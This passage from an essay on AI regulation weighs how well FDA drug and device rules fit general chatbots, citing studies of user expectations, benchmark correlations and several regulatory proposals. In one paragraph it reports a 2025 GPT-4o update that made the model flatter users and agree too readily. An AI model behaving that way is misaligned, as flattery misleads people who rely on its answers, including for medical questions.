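The EU's similarity rule applies an idea from device regulation to AI, and several scholars want regulators to borrow far more from the FDA. Their case depends on how closely AI's spread into new uses resembles that of drugs and devices. People come to trust an AI model beyond its tested uses much as doctors came to trust gabapentin. But a general model differs greatly from a drug, in ways that strengthen the case for regulation in some places and weaken it in others.

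### Use is cheap and evidence is expensive

In both fields, trying a new use takes far less effort than finding out whether it works. A doctor could prescribe flecainide in a minute, but researchers needed a trial of about 1,500 heart patients to show that drugs like it were killing people.

The imbalance is greater for chatbots. A patient who wants to try gabapentin for back pain needs a doctor's prescription and money for the capsules, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can ask it about a lump by typing another sentence. US gabapentin prescriptions took 14 years to rise about two and a half times. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT was receiving more than 200 million health questions a week just over three years after its launch.

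### What people expect after one good answer

Doctors who prescribe off-label usually reason from a drug's mechanism or from similar drugs, whereas chatbot users mostly reason from the answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how chatbot users do this. It asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including arithmetic, law and moral philosophy.

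For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did change their estimate, they were often wrong. Meta's Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions, but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

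Such errors can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. If the user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers are wrong.

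To test whether this happens with real models, the team scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the answers, with 1 as a perfect match. They used a small language model trained on the survey to simulate people's expectations.

| Model | Score if users rely on answers they think at least 50% likely to be right | Score if users require 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
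| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. The table supports this only weakly, because the gap in the last column is about one point and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. That column mostly measures how much people would have doubted the models' wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have given both Alpaca and GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. The evidence is stronger that people could not tell where any of the models would fail. All eight models are now old, and users may have become better at predicting such failures since.

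Newer experiments suggest that the habit persists. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy varied by task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. Most of the earlier belief did not carry over, but people were slow to correct the part that did.

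People also seem to apply human standards to AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people expected a language model to have trouble with the same things a person would. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites evidence that people treat AI agents as a single intelligence even after seeing signs that they are not.

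### General models are built to transfer

A drug's success against epilepsy is little evidence that it will relieve back pain. AI developers, by contrast, train general models on text about nearly every subject so that ability in one area will carry over to others, and test scores show that much of it does.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated.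 Zhu also found that a model's average score on the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its results on tests that imitate paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks to a single factor.

A model that leads on coding tests can reasonably be expected to be among the better ones on medical questions, and no comparable rule exists for drugs. But the correlation between scores on different tests has exceptions, and part of it comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall.

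Recent models may also be more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024. In late 2024 companies began releasing models trained to reason at length, and the figure for models after that was 64%, but that group contained only four models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a smaller second pattern, named after Anthropic's Claude models, in which models do well on multi-step tasks and poorly on vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of ability that predicts their scores well, but notes that one number cannot capture all their differences.

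Even with a correlation of 0.79, using one benchmark to predict another reduces the typical error by only about 39%. Correlations also compare models with one another, not with the standard a use requires. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on medical exams and 30%, 40% and 50% when real patients use them. The correlation is perfect, yet none gives patients the right answer more than half the time. The Oxford trial found this kind of gap between chatbots working alone and people using them, and benchmarks that test a model alone cannot reveal it.

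### A changing product with no doctor in between

Gabapentin is the same molecule it was in 1993, so an old trial of it still applies. But evidence about a chatbot can go out of date in months, as happened when the models in the Oxford trial were replaced.

Model updates are also harder to assess than updates to ordinary software. Kim points out that a programmer who fixes a bug usually knows which function will change, whereas retraining may alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Kim therefore thinks the FDA's advance change plans suit software repairs better than retrained models.

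But being able to change a product is also an advantage. Surgeons had to operate again to remove a faulty hip implant, while a developer can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once. A model that people have downloaded is harder to correct, as the hip was. The difference is also partly the company's choice, because it can keep an old version available.

The absence of a doctor matters more. The law allows off-label prescribing because a trained person with a duty to the patient decides whether the drug suits that patient. When people take a chatbot's advice at home, no such person checks whether it suits them. Doctors were still an imperfect safeguard, because they could not see the extra deaths that heart-rhythm drugs were causing, and Warner-Lambert paid to influence their judgement. Neither doctors nor chatbot users can detect a small increase in harm across many people,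 although a developer with records of millions of conversations might if it looked for one.

### Cheap tests and the reasons to avoid them

Testing a model on a new task can cost far less than a drug trial. Kim notes that researchers can test many models at once on the same data, without collecting new data for each one. Most medical AI does not need volunteers throughout testing, though Kim still wants a final trial in real clinical use. Fraile Navarro's team tested six models on a set of written cases, whereas the CATT investigators had to treat patients' eyes for two years.

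Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a developer not to check how its model handles a common use. But the cheapest tests can mislead, as exam questions and simulated patients did in the Oxford study.

Cheap tests also don't remove the commercial reason to avoid testing. In the earlier invented example of a drug that already sold well off-label, the company would expect to lose $100 million even if the trial were free, because a failed trial would drive away doctors who already prescribed the drug. A chatbot developer whose users already ask medical questions has a similar reason not to test the answers carefully.

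Outside researchers can test unstudied uses more easily with AI than with drugs. Ramaswamy's team needed only written cases to test ChatGPT Health, while an independent drug trial usually needs a public funder. Outside researchers still need access to the product, however, which Fraile Navarro's team did not have for ChatGPT Health.

### One fault in every field

A drug harms only the people who take it, usually in a few characteristic ways. A general model may help with medicine, law and software, so one fault can affect all three. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily, whatever the subject. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had not specifically tested for flattery before release.

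People who ask the same model may get the same mistake. Medicine has partial parallels, such as the pharmacy whose contaminated syringes blinded several patients. But different doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion can help a patient.

### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt argued that the United States should create a regulator before an AI disaster forced it to. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a drug safety law the next year. Tutt expected algorithms to follow the same course of crisis and response. To the objection that regulation was premature, he replied that AI was developing so fast that it could become too late to regulate almost at once.

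The agency Tutt proposed would leave most software alone and concentrate on the most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms. Some would need approval before sale, based on evidence that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that their makers had taken steps to prevent harmful misuse. The agency could attach conditions, such as approving a self-driving system only for motorways. Tutt also suggested that off-label use could carry legal penalties, which would be stricter than drug law.

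Tutt wanted a single agency partly because he saw that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. But his test for approval needs a stated use. If a chatbot company listed a few uses, much of what its customers do would fall outside the law. If it claimed to offer general assistance, no trial could show that the product is safe and effective for everything. The requirement to prevent harmful misuse is more promising because it does not depend on a list of uses.

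Even a single, well-defined use can require a lot of testing. One of Tutt's sample standards would require evidence, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To meet it, a car would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* proposes a lighter approach for medical algorithms. Developers would disclose the information behind their products, and hospitals, doctors and insurers would help the FDA evaluate them. This approach relies on buyers testing what they buy, but many US hospitals have not checked their predictive models locally. People who use a chatbot at home have no such buyer to test it for them.

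### Approving a model by its dangers

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's approval system would work badly for the most advanced general models. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and many companies may modify a model or build on it after its release. Nobody can yet put good probabilities on the worst harms, and the harms can spread to people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell recommended learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

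*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and draws mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. Under its proposal, a developer planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing would first need permission. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements, and the developer would propose an experiment to meet each one. A model that passed would receive a card stating the conditions under which the developer may release it.

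This scheme can handle a product with no fixed list of uses, because its requirements can be based on dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach with its four main risks. But a certificate based on dangers would not show whether the model's advice about chest pain is any good. US drug law had a similar gap until 1962, when it began to require proof that drugs worked.

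*Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for them are major challenges, and that a computing threshold may be a poor way to pick out dangerous models. A developer might also use an uncertified model internally.

### Drug-style labels

Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie proposed in 2024 that AI systems used in health care should carry labels like those on prescription drugs. Ghassemi explained in MIT News' *3 Questions* that a label would state when and where the training data came from, which studies the developer had completed and what side effects to expect. Developers and the organisations that deploy the models would write the labels, and government agencies could check the claims.

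Ghassemi accepts that time and place are less informative about a generative model that can do many tasks, so she wants its label to separate approved uses from unapproved ones. If a developer has tested a model for turning doctors' notes into billing codes, for example, the label could report that the model overbills for certain conditions and warn hospitals not to use it to decide which patients see a specialist.

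A chatbot's label could list its approved uses, since it would only need to include those someone has tested. It could never list every unapproved use, so any use it didn't mention would have to count as untested. Such a label would clearly separate tested from untested uses, which nothing now does for chatbots. It would probably not keep people to the tested uses, given that doctors write most gabapentin prescriptions for uses outside the drug's label.

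Labels for AI might do more good by influencing developers than by informing readers. Ghassemi argues that developers who know they must disclose their training data will choose it more carefully.

### Devices, drugs or a new centre

Kim considers three ways for the FDA to regulate medical AI. The most modest would keep it under the device rules but require each new product to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data that its developer had not used in training. The FDA's experiments with lighter review give Kim little confidence. In one pilot, the agency offered faster review to nine companies that it judged excellent, much as Harrison.ai later asked it to trust experienced makers. When the pilot ended, the FDA conceded that it lacked the legal authority for this approach. Its systems for tracking harm after sale have also had missing and inaccurate reports.

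Kim's second option is to treat medical AI as a drug. Researchers often cannot trace how a drug or an AI system works, so they have to test both on the people they are meant for. But the FDA's drug centre has little expertise in software, and testing each new version as a new drug would clash with the constant updates software needs.

The third option is a new FDA centre for medical AI, which could also collect test data and develop benchmarks. Kim thinks it would suit the technology best in the long run, because AI is blurring the line between medical products and the people who use them. One radiotherapy system already reads scans, plans the treatment and delivers it. But the FDA lost many staff in 2025, which is an obstacle.

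All three options are for medical AI, so they would apply to a general chatbot only if the law treated it as a medical product. The device option would then be immediately difficult to use, because a company would have to decide which predicate and which test data could stand for every question a patient might ask. Drug-style trials could test a few common uses, such as deciding whether to go to hospital, but would leave the rest untested. A new centre could write rules for general models, but Kim does not say what they would be.

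Kim raises the possibility that some AI systems might one day become licensed practitioners. Medicine already licenses doctors without a fixed list of tasks, by testing a sample of what they need to know and trusting the result to generalise. That works partly because people are good at judging what another person can do from what they have seen that person do. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, people were much worse at judging a language model this way.
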